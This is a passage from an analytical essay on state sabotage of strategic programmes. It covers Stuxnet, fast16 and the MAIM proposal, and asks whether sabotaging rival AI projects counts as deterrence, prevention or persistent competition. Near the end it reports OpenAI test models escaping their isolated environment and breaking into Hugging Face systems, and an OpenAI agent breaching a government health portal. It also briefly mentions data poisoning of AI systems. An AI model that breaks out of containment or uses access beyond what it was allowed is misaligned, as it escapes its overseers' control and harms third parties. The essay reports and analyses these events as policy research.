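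But the officials' forecast is secret, and they were assessing their own operation. The public figures make a long interruption of output hard to believe. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, an average of about 1,500 kilograms a year. Losing two years of production at that rate would have left Iran about 3,000 kilograms short, and no gap of that size appears in the inspectors' reports. A three-month loss, about 370 kilograms, would be easy to miss. If Stuxnet did set Iran back two years, it must have done so by slowing the plant's expansion.

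In a February 2011 update, Albright and colleagues wrote that Stuxnet had helped slow the plant's expansion but had not delayed "the continued buildup" of enriched uranium (quoted in TradeArabia). This seems the most defensible reading of the public evidence.

### Recovery, discovery and Iran's response

A small delay could still matter if the attackers could repeat it. The best argument that they could was that Iran had limited materials for making centrifuges. The February update, quoted in the Iran Times, estimated that Iran might have enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 of this type. It had already installed 9,000, lost perhaps 1,000 to ordinary breakage and lost another 1,000 to Stuxnet. That left materials for between 1,000 and 4,000 more, so a few more attacks of the same size could have used up the reserve.

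A Belarusian security company found Stuxnet in June 2010, which let Iran look for the real cause of its centrifuge failures. Albright and Stricker, in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011*, judged that the country had largely recovered. By late 2013 it had installed about 18,000 centrifuges of the type Stuxnet had attacked, so it had either obtained more material to build them or had more all along.

There is also no clear sign of lasting damage to the plant's efficiency. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), the plant's yield of enriched uranium per unit of raw material rose after the attack. In October 2011 it was about the same as in the summer of 2009, just before Stuxnet is thought to have arrived.

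Barzashka thinks the attack may even have helped Iran, because the Iranians learned to protect their plants better and other countries came to believe the programme had suffered a major setback, which let Iran progress quietly. Her first reason is persuasive, but the second is hard to reconcile with the harsher sanctions that the Security Council imposed in June 2010 and the European oil embargo of 2012.

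Iran also built up its own hacking forces and attacked American banks and Saudi Aramco within about two years. Aanonsen reports that several scholars date a cyber arms race from Stuxnet. A fair account of the operation's costs would include some of this later damage. Slayton thought that even without counting this damage, Stuxnet had probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, because they needed expensive intelligence about how the plant worked. She adds that both sides valued the nuclear programme so highly that the expense may have seemed worthwhile anyway.

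Lindsay offers a reason why Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with missiles. He argues that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact. A state sabotages quietly because it fears that open force would start a war, and the victim limits its response for the same reason. On this view Stuxnet was preventive, but it depended on deterrence to keep it from escalating into war.

In April 2021 a blackout hit Natanz. Early reports blamed hackers, and later ones explosives. The nuclear analyst David Albright told Zetter, in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, that losing both main and backup power would have destroyed some machines, because operators have to slow them gradually. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before. Whatever damage it did, the blackout also gave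 the government an occasion to take a step it might otherwise have found hard to justify.

### The discovery of fast16

In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that interfered with programs engineers and scientists use for very precise calculations. SecurityWeek reports evidence that it may be American. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, says that it is probably American and that it was used against Iran years before Stuxnet.

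Engineers who trusted the corrupted results might build a part that failed, or give up on a design that would have worked. Of these cases, this one is most like sabotaging the training of an AI system, because the target was a computation. Paganini, in *Fast16*, quotes the researchers calling it "a harbinger" for attacks on very expensive computing of national importance, including nuclear research.

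Nobody has shown publicly that fast16 delayed anything. An outsider would see a research programme with some disappointing results whether the sabotage had succeeded or failed. The plan could not have included a threat, since the sabotage worked only while the victims trusted their computers' results.

### North Korea's missiles

The United States also tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme at about the time of the Iranian operation. Reuters reported in 2015 that the attempt failed because the Americans could not reach the machines that ran the programme. North Korea's isolation protected it, much as persistence theorists would expect of a state that avoids constant contact.

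The better-known effort targeted missiles. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean test launches. Supporters believed the programme had delayed North Korea's ability to hit an American city by several years. The government has published no evidence for this.

Their case rested partly on the Musudan, a medium-range missile that failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the missile would have failed without interference. If the normal failure rate were 10%, the chance of seven or more failures in eight tests would be less than one in a million. At 50% it would be about 3.5%, and at 70% about 26%. Nobody outside North Korea knows the normal failure rate, but it was probably high. The Musudan had an unfamiliar engine, and North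 Korea sometimes launched two in a day, leaving no time to fix the first one's faults before the second launch. Its engineers may have repeated one mistake several times, in which case the eight tests are not independent evidence.

Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in North Korean missiles, also pointed out in *Foreign Policy* that about three-quarters of the country's launches since 2014 had succeeded. That success rate would be odd if the United States could reliably make missiles fail. The United States may have had access to only one type of missile, but that is a much smaller claim.

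Kim Jong Un reportedly suspected sabotage by the autumn of 2016 and ordered an investigation. Unlike at Natanz, stopping the tests would have ended the damage automatically, because there would have been no launches to sabotage. The failures might have discouraged him, which would have been deterrence by denial. Instead North Korea dropped the Musudan and turned to a different engine. It flew its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, about three and a half years after Obama's order. Without sabotage it might have reached that point sooner, or it might have spent longer perfecting a worse missile.

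### From covert disruption to air strikes on Iran

If fast16 was used against Iran, covert sabotage of the country's nuclear programme had been going on for about twenty years by June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed the programme openly. According to the Hertie School, which hosted a talk by Lindsay, he now regards Stuxnet as only one part of two decades of discreet campaigns.

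Iran was much closer to being able to build a bomb at the end of this period than at the start. Before the strikes it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Sabotage had evidently not stopped the programme, though it may have slowed it. The absence of an Iranian bomb is not good evidence of what sabotage achieved, because American intelligence judged at the time that Iran had chosen not to build one.

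The supporters' best argument is that sabotage gave diplomacy more time and kept Israel from bombing Iran in 2010. The nuclear agreement that the Obama administration negotiated with Iran in 2015 lends this some support. Under it, Iran removed some 13,000 centrifuges, about thirteen times as many as Stuxnet is thought to have broken, and gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, a year after Trump withdrew from the agreement. However, it is difficult to say that the talks succeeded because Stuxnet had held the programme back, since Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing until the interim deal of November 2013.

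The 2025 strikes followed a clearer demand. Trump had given Iran about two months to reach a deal, and his negotiators wanted it to stop enriching uranium. Israel attacked just after the deadline. Until the attack, this looks like compellence, although Israel had not promised to leave Iran alone if it accepted the American terms. The bombing itself was prevention, because it was meant to remove the capability whatever Iran decided.

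Even after strikes with thousands of kilograms of explosives, there was no agreed estimate of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Inspectors lost track of the uranium enriched to 60%. Eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, so the strikes had not resolved the conflict either.

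### What so few cases can show

| Case | Did the target receive a demand? | Would stopping have ended the attacks? | Did the attack need secrecy? | What happened to the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16, 2005 | None known | Unknown | Yes, throughout | Unknown |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | A public UN demand, not tied to sabotage | Nobody offered this | Yes, throughout | Iran largely recovered by 2011 |
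| North Korean missile tests, from 2014 | A UN ban on tests, not tied to sabotage | Yes, for launches | Yes, to hide the cause of failure | Unproven; overcome by 2017 |
| Natanz blackout, 2021 | None known | Nobody offered this | Until the power failed | Iran resumed and enriched further |
| Air strikes on Iran, 2025 | Yes, from Washington | Washington offered a deal; Israel made no promise | Only beforehand | Disputed, from months to two years |

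The covert cases fit prevention much better than coercion, because secrecy made the sabotage more damaging but nearly useless for bargaining. They don't fit persistent engagement well either, because the attackers were trying to stop a particular future weapon and could have ended the sabotage if Iran or North Korea had given that weapon up.

Stuxnet shows that a state can sabotage a programme its rival considers vital without starting a war, but not how likely war would be the next time, especially if the victim were stronger. Iran and North Korea were both poor, under sanctions and far weaker than their attackers. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, a finding that gives little guidance about sabotage between equals.

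Aanonsen worries instead that experts based much of their belief in the usefulness of cyber operations on Stuxnet, and that governments then acted on that belief. New evidence might change the assessment, since fast16 was not publicly described until more than twenty years after it was made. Other operations like it may exist, including failures that nobody noticed.

Delay is easiest to measure at Natanz, because international inspectors visited throughout and published their centrifuge counts. Even so, careful analysts using those figures still disagree about whether Iran lost two years, three months or nothing. North Korea had no such inspectors, and AI laboratories have none either, so estimates of delay in both cases would depend almost entirely on what the saboteur or the victim chose to reveal.

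## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects

In March 2025 three Americans proposed that the prospect of sabotage could restrain the race for advanced AI: Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable its project, and they hope this expectation will discourage states from trying.

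### The danger and the ladder

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten other states whether or not its owner could control it. Losing control of it would endanger everyone, while an owner that kept control might develop new weapons so quickly that rivals could no longer resist. In the worst case, the owner could neutralise rivals' nuclear forces, for example by locating every missile submarine.

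The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation designs a better one. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could catch up. A government that saw this coming might act while it still could, as American officials considered doing against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe five steps open to such a government:

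1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a project so that the finished AI system disappoints. The authors cite Stuxnet as the model.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, which the victim would notice.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets. The authors think these are probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

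*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI powers, because sabotaging AI projects is fairly easy and protecting them is hard. A state could bury its data centres, but the paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long and that total costs would reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a danger.

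They think the standoff will need active measures to stay stable. They want governments to tell one another what the steps of escalation are, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend better cyber capabilities, to make missiles less tempting, and data centres far from cities, in case a state fires missiles anyway. Inspections would help states avoid attacking ordinary commercial AI. AI powers would also agree not to fortify their projects, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reduces the conditions for stability to two, that each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

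### From "preventively sabotage" to "threaten to sabotage"

*Superintelligence Strategy* soon changed its description of its central mechanism. In an early version of the executive summary, from March 2025, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the version dated 14 April 2025, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The April abstract, however, still describes a bid for dominance as "met with preventive sabotage by rivals".

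This mostly changed the label. Moving from preventive attacks to threats would have been a change of substance, because a threat gives the rival a chance to avoid being attacked, but the early version already called MAIM a potentially stable deterrence regime and recommended clearly communicated escalation ladders. The April version still lets a state expect to lose its project if any rival thinks the risk unacceptable, and doesn't specify what would guarantee the project's safety. Replacing "competing" with "destabilizing" may be the more useful edit, because it at least suggests that some rival projects would be safe.

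The terms used to describe the proposal kept changing. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article setting out the proposal, refers to "the threat of preemptive sabotage". In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM "represents AI preemption" and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, while still calling it deterrence.

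Some of the confusion comes from mixing a forecast with a recommendation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell whether the paper predicts that states will behave this way or recommends that they do. A reply in the comments, written on behalf of the paper, concedes that this "could have been clearer". According to the reply, the paper forecasts that states can cripple one another's large AI projects and have reasons to do so, and it recommends that they preserve this mutual vulnerability even as the technology changes.

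Some proposals call for one-sided rather than mutual sabotage. In a 2026 report on superpowers and artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches human reasoning), the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States should do if China develops AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as suggesting that it try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. Bombing, the only method the headline mentions, would be the "final option" and the most dangerous. Stokes is describing what a country might do after falling behind, when a threat would come too late to deter the project.

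### What a rival can see

MAIM requires governments to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) gives an estimate of 751 megawatts for the direct power draw of one Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic. A site that large can't be hidden, but satellite photographs don't show what the computers inside are doing.

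Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons to expect mistakes. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms matter too. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and may be spread across many laboratories. Finally, an agent who gets close enough to judge a project can also steal from it, so the victim may not believe the spying is only for reassurance.

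Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 20 large AI projects and one is a real bid for superintelligence. Spies recognise the real one 90% of the time and wrongly flag each harmless one 10% of the time. On average they will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects, so about two alarms in three will be false. A government that waits for more certainty risks missing the real one. Arnold thinks fear of missing it could push each side to attack first, particularly if it believes the other is reasoning the same way.

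Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM, which would reduce them through inspections and regular communication. They are right that governments would misjudge one another without MAIM. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, had already found a problem with this answer. The team points out that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the threat isn't credible until a state has the inspections it needs to tell when to carry it out. The only solution MIRI sees is to threaten targets unconnected to dangerous AI, which would look much more like blackmail.

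### Where to draw the line

AI improves a little at a time, so its progress is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China should object if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. Schelling described the same gradient problem for small provocations.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They say disruption would clearly be warranted at that point. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. It also doubts that governments could draw the line much earlier without including a lot of ordinary work, since a model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, and developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. MIRI would rather restrict the manufacture of advanced chips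 or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders could monitor more easily. These restrictions would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. If it took days or weeks, a rival might not have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are of months to years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so these are forecasts, and a government that relied on them would be taking a large risk.

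Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example is weaker than it looks, because fear of retaliation is not the only possible explanation for why no such attack has happened. Everyone would also know if the grid went down, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether an AI project had crossed the line.

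### Delay, recovery and dispersal

If a rival does detect the project and decides to act, MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow it down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. In the policy exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going more slowly. The author calls this a limited sample. Players in an exercise also don't have to answer to shareholders for a lost training run, as a real company might.

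A small delay might matter if the race were close. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If Chinese sabotage delayed American developers by three months, the American lead would fall to three months. If the United States then delayed Chinese developers by the same amount, the lead would return to six. Equally effective sabotage by both sides would slow them both without changing the lead. That might please people who fear a loss of control over AI, but it would do little for a government that fears domination by a rival.

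Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could rebuild destroyed data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI still needs billions of dollars of hardware in enormous, hot buildings, and that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. For now this seems a reasonable answer about physical vulnerability, but it is less convincing about cyberattacks, because a project that is hard to hide can still be easy to restart.

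Within weeks of the paper's release, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND made a simpler objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, that halting a programme would hurt a state about as much as suffering a MAIM attack. A state that expects to lose its programme either way might as well keep going, in case the attack fails. To persuade it to stop, the rival would have to threaten something worse or offer something in return.

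In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja lower the standard. They don't think a state would really race to build superintelligence whatever the consequences, but they say MAIM would still be useful against one that did. It could steer that state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, others would also have good evidence of its intentions. This may all be true, but a rival that slows down and fortifies its projects has not been deterred, so the reply describes a contest of attrition.

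They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who would carry it out. Yet elsewhere in the same essay they want early attacks to signal that a line has been crossed. Secrecy makes such signals harder to understand, as it does in tacit bargaining, so the attacks would probably have to be overt, which carries more risk.

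*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to leave their data centres vulnerable. But they also want AI companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists and criminals. Better passwords, vetted employees and isolated networks would also keep out a rival's spies, and it isn't clear how a company could block thieves while remaining vulnerable to rival states.

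### The risk of a wider conflict

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the Trump administration suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance, which may never come, than a nuclear war they had helped to start. Most people today would also see an attack on a data centre as far more provocative than training an AI model.

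Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change. They argue that governments will come to see a unilateral bid for superintelligence as an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. When Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of the bid for dominance. Both descriptions could be accurate, as in the security dilemma that Healey and Snyder see in persistent engagement. Mild reactions to past cyber operations offer little reassurance here, because few of those operations threatened anything so valuable.

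RAND researchers have since developed alternatives that rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out a conflict, without slowing its progress. This is almost the reverse of MAIM's advice on vulnerability. The RAND researchers argue that a country has less reason to panic if it can survive an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fortifying AI projects gives rivals a reason to strike while they still can.

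### Spying on AI developers

Several cases of spying or suspected spying on AI companies are public. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but not that a Chinese agency had sent him.

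Other cases are less conclusive. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that suspected China-based hackers had sent malicious emails to its employees but had failed to get in. In 2023, an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. According to the New York Times, the company believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

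Espionage is not sabotage, because the owner still has whatever the spy copies. Hendrycks and colleagues blur the distinction by putting the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) on the same step of their escalation ladder as covert sabotage. Theft does narrow the gap between rivals, which is the reason given in the reply to Wildeford and Delaney. But the leader's project keeps running, and a second country can now build on the stolen model, so theft does nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI and may make one more likely.

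### No known sabotage campaign

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly documented a sustained campaign by any state to sabotage another's AI projects. In April 2025, MIRI asked why states had not gone beyond export controls, which openly restrict a rival's access to chips without damaging anything it has built. States may not yet believe that superintelligence is close or would be decisive, or they may find theft more useful.

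Sabotage of AI projects may also be happening secretly. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so a saboteur could hide among ordinary failures, as the makers of fast16 did for two decades. The lack of public cases is therefore good evidence against large, visible attacks but does little to rule out small, hidden ones.

The lack of visible sabotage does not show that MAIM is working. Successful deterrence would explain it, but should also lead developers to avoid the recursion that is meant to trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most frontier AI companies are planning for such a recursion.

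No state was behind the best-known intrusion at an AI company in 2026. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The canary in the AI coal mine*, an opinion column in Business Standard, describes them as pursuing their assigned task, a difficult cybersecurity problem. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Wildeford and Delaney had warned that AI systems might carry out attacks with no clear operator. If something similar happened during a crisis between China and the United States, four days might be long enough for the victim to blame the wrong country.

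### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

States have physically attacked data centres, though not to stop an AI project. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Outages from the strikes disrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service.

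About a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets. It then threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates belonging to Stargate, an AI infrastructure project that includes OpenAI. Help Net Security reports that the strike did not occur. The Stargate threat came closer to being a threat against an AI project, but Iran made it during a war with the United States and was not demanding that anyone stop developing superintelligence.

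In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify this. Amazon eventually said that its Bahrain facility and one of its three zones in the Emirates were beyond recovery, according to a Reuters report relayed in ABNA24's *Amazon Web Services Says Iran Strikes Destroyed Cloud Facilities*. The company traced the damage to the March attacks. Most of its Bahrain customers had already moved their work elsewhere by the time the region went offline in April. Moving a bank's records is much easier than moving a training run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but the strikes still illustrate the critics' point about dispersal, because much of the work continued elsewhere even though Iran destroyed the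 buildings.

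## Is sabotage of AI projects deterrence, prevention or persistent competition?

The answer depends on how and why a government attacks a rival's AI project. If it secretly spoils the rival's training runs to keep it from building a dangerous system, it is practising prevention, however many times it repeats the attack. Stealing each new model the rival builds is closer to persistent competition. It is practising deterrence if it publicly warns the rival that it will lose its project if it exceeds a certain limit.

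Nobody appears to have published a study that applies persistent engagement to the sabotage of AI projects, so the comparison below is original. The closest work is about AI systems that armed forces already use, for example to watch their networks for intruders. Whyte (2020), in *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects*, considers what happens to the doctrine if states start "poisoning" such systems by corrupting the data they learn from. He notes that persistent engagement treats espionage as acceptable, and that poisoning may look even less like an attack than espionage does. He therefore expects that states will need to show or declare where espionage ends and poisoning begins. States would face the same problem with a model that a laboratory is still developing.

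### Six tests

Six questions help to tell the strategies apart:

1. **Does success depend on the target's choice?** Deterrence and compellence work only if the target's leaders decide to hold back or give way. Prevention and persistent competition can work whatever they decide.
2. **Is there a communicated demand?** A government can't comply with a demand that it has never heard.
3. **Would compliance end the campaign?** If not, the target has no reason to comply.
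4. **Does the operation need secrecy?** Secrecy helps sabotage and hinders bargaining.
5. **Is the effect cumulative or decisive?** Persistent competition works through many small gains. Prevention has to stop or delay one particular thing.
6. **Does the harm stay below the armed-attack threshold?** Agreed competition ends there.

The table applies them to four hypothetical campaigns.

| Test | Continuous theft of model weights | Covert, repeated degradation of training | Public red line backed by one disabling attack | Disruption of a laboratory's systems being used for hacking |
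|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the target's choice? | No | No | The threat does, the attack doesn't | No |
| Communicated demand? | No | No | Yes | Sometimes: stop the hacking |
| Would compliance end it? | There is nothing to comply with | Nobody offers this | It has to, or the threat is pointless | It should |
| Needs secrecy? | Yes, to keep access | Yes, throughout | For the access, not for the demand | Only beforehand |
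| Cumulative or decisive? | Cumulative | Meant to be cumulative | Meant to be decisive | Temporary |
| Below the armed-attack threshold? | Yes | Probably, if no machinery breaks | Uncertain | Yes, if it stays limited |
| Closest description | Persistent competition | Prevention | Deterrence by denial, then prevention | Defend forward |

Theft of model weights is the easiest case to classify. It is a cyber fait accompli, because the thief takes the gain directly and demands nothing from the victim. A stolen model goes out of date within months, so the thief has to keep coming back, much as persistence theorists would predict. Rovner would call the same campaign ordinary spying, and under either description it isn't sabotage.

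Covert degradation of training is harder to classify, because most of the tests have the same answer for prevention and persistent competition. One way to separate them is to suppose that the rival gave up its bid for superintelligence, let inspectors confirm this, and went on building ordinary commercial models. A saboteur practising prevention would then stop, while one practising persistent competition would continue, because it always benefits from a weaker competitor. The table classifies such sabotage as prevention because people usually propose it out of fear of one particular future system. But the victim can't know which kind of saboteur it faces, and would be wise to assume persistent competition, which is worse for it.

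A public red line is deterrence by denial as long as the rival stays behind it, because the threat is that the project will fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of a possible line at training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill at cyber operations. If the rival has already crossed the line, the same demand becomes compellence. If the rival ignores the demand and the attack goes ahead, the attack is prevention, like the 2025 air strikes on Iran. The attacker has to advertise its willingness to attack while keeping its access secret, perhaps for years.

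American policy for protecting its own AI projects may move towards deterrence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, largely secret policy for officials and a short, deliberately vaguer public statement. The responses it suggests are sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which would be deterrence by punishment and, unlike a disabling attack, don't require access to the target.

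Of the four, only disrupting a laboratory's systems because hackers are using them clearly falls under defend forward, since it disrupts hostile activity. This situation is now plausible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He concluded that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and did not suggest disrupting Chinese ones.

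The argument also applies to American companies. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If hacking by a model justifies disrupting the laboratory that built it, Australia had grounds to disrupt OpenAI, a conclusion the US government would surely reject.

There is also a practical difficulty, because the computers that run a hacking agent may later train the laboratory's next model. A government that wanted to delay a rival's AI could soon find some hacking to respond to, and then disable far more than was needed to stop it. The compliance test would show this, at least to the operators themselves, because disruption that continues after the hacking has stopped is prevention.

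### The case for persistent competition

A supporter of cyber persistence theory could fairly say that AI laboratories are a clear example of constant contact. They hold some of the most valuable files in the world, employ thousands of people whose email accounts can be targeted, and depend on many suppliers. Foreign hackers can try to break in at any time, and some evidently do. A government that waited for a clear act of aggression before responding would repeat what the theorists regard as the mistake of the years before 2018.

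The theory is also broader than the American strategy based on it. Healey and Snyder summarise it as requiring a state to keep eroding its rival's national security while countering the rival's attempts to do the same. This summary doesn't limit the targets to hackers. If advanced AI is becoming a main source of national power, slowing a rival's AI research would directly erode its position.

*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives a more technical reason for early intrusion. Nobody has found a way to make a machine-learning system robust against every attack, and defending against one kind may open the system to another. When an attack looks imminent, the best protection may therefore be to get into the adversary's networks first and learn about its capabilities. This supports spying on a rival's AI work rather than damaging it,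 but an operator who has broken in to spy could also interfere with the work.

The best argument for the persistent approach is that it needs little information. To enforce a red line, a state has to recognise the one project that crosses it, which Arnold thinks is very difficult. If the state instead slightly slows every large AI project in the rival country, it doesn't need to know which of them is dangerous, but most of the damage falls on harmless work.

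### The case against

Training an AI model is not the malicious cyber activity that defend forward is meant to disrupt. It is usually a company making a product. The trained model might later help hackers, but so might computer science graduates, and nobody thinks the 2018 strategy authorised attacks on universities. A government could still decide to sabotage AI training for other reasons, but it would need to defend that decision on its merits, because eight years of operations against botnets and troll farms are not a precedent for it.

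The theorists' expectation of stability is also hard to apply to the sabotage of AI projects. Healey and Snyder distinguish two kinds of limited competition. In a balanced competition, each side tries to do well within permanent bounds rather than seek overall dominance. Restraint comes fairly naturally, since each side can get most of what it wants without escalating. In a competition for dominance, both sides are careful for now, but each hopes to shift the balance decisively and then impose its own rules. Each side has a lot to lose by giving in, so both are likely to take growing risks to see who gives in first.

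Cyber persistence theory leans towards the balanced kind, in their view. AI does not look like that at the moment. In November 2026, President Trump told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If Chinese leaders believe the same, they have little reason to treat the sabotage of their laboratories as part of normal rivalry.

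Such contests have ended in different ways. Healey and Snyder mention the Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain forced France to back down over a disputed post in Africa without a war, and the great-power crises between 1905 and 1914, after which the rivals stopped caring about limits. The same kind of brinkmanship produced both outcomes, and participants at the time could not easily have told which one they were heading for.

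A supporter could answer that cyber conflict has so far been much less severe than this. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that such conflict escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it. But hardly any past cyberattacks targeted programmes that a strong state regarded as vital.

On balance, persistent engagement describes the methods of a covert campaign to degrade AI projects better than it describes the campaign's purpose, which would be prevention. The operators would stay in constant contact with the target and adapt as it closed each gap, work that would probably be familiar to Cyber Command. But their government would be trying to stop a particular AI system from being built, and would judge the campaign by whether it succeeded in that.

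### How much delay a constant loss would cause

Prevention succeeds only if the delay is long enough to matter, and a simple calculation with illustrative numbers suggests that steady sabotage would delay AI projects only a little.

Take first a project that works at a constant rate, such as digging a tunnel, and would normally finish in 24 months. If saboteurs destroy 20% of the work as it goes along, the project advances at 80% of its normal rate and takes

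24 / 0.8 = 30 months.

The delay is six months, and a tunnel twice as long would lose twelve.

Now take an AI project that will reach some dangerous level of ability once it has done a certain total amount of computing. Suppose that its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows tenfold every year. Saboteurs again spoil 20% of everything. To end up with the same useful total, the project has to do 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much computing as before. But something that grows tenfold in a year grows by a quarter in little more than five weeks:

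12 × log₁₀(1.25) ≈ 1.2 months.

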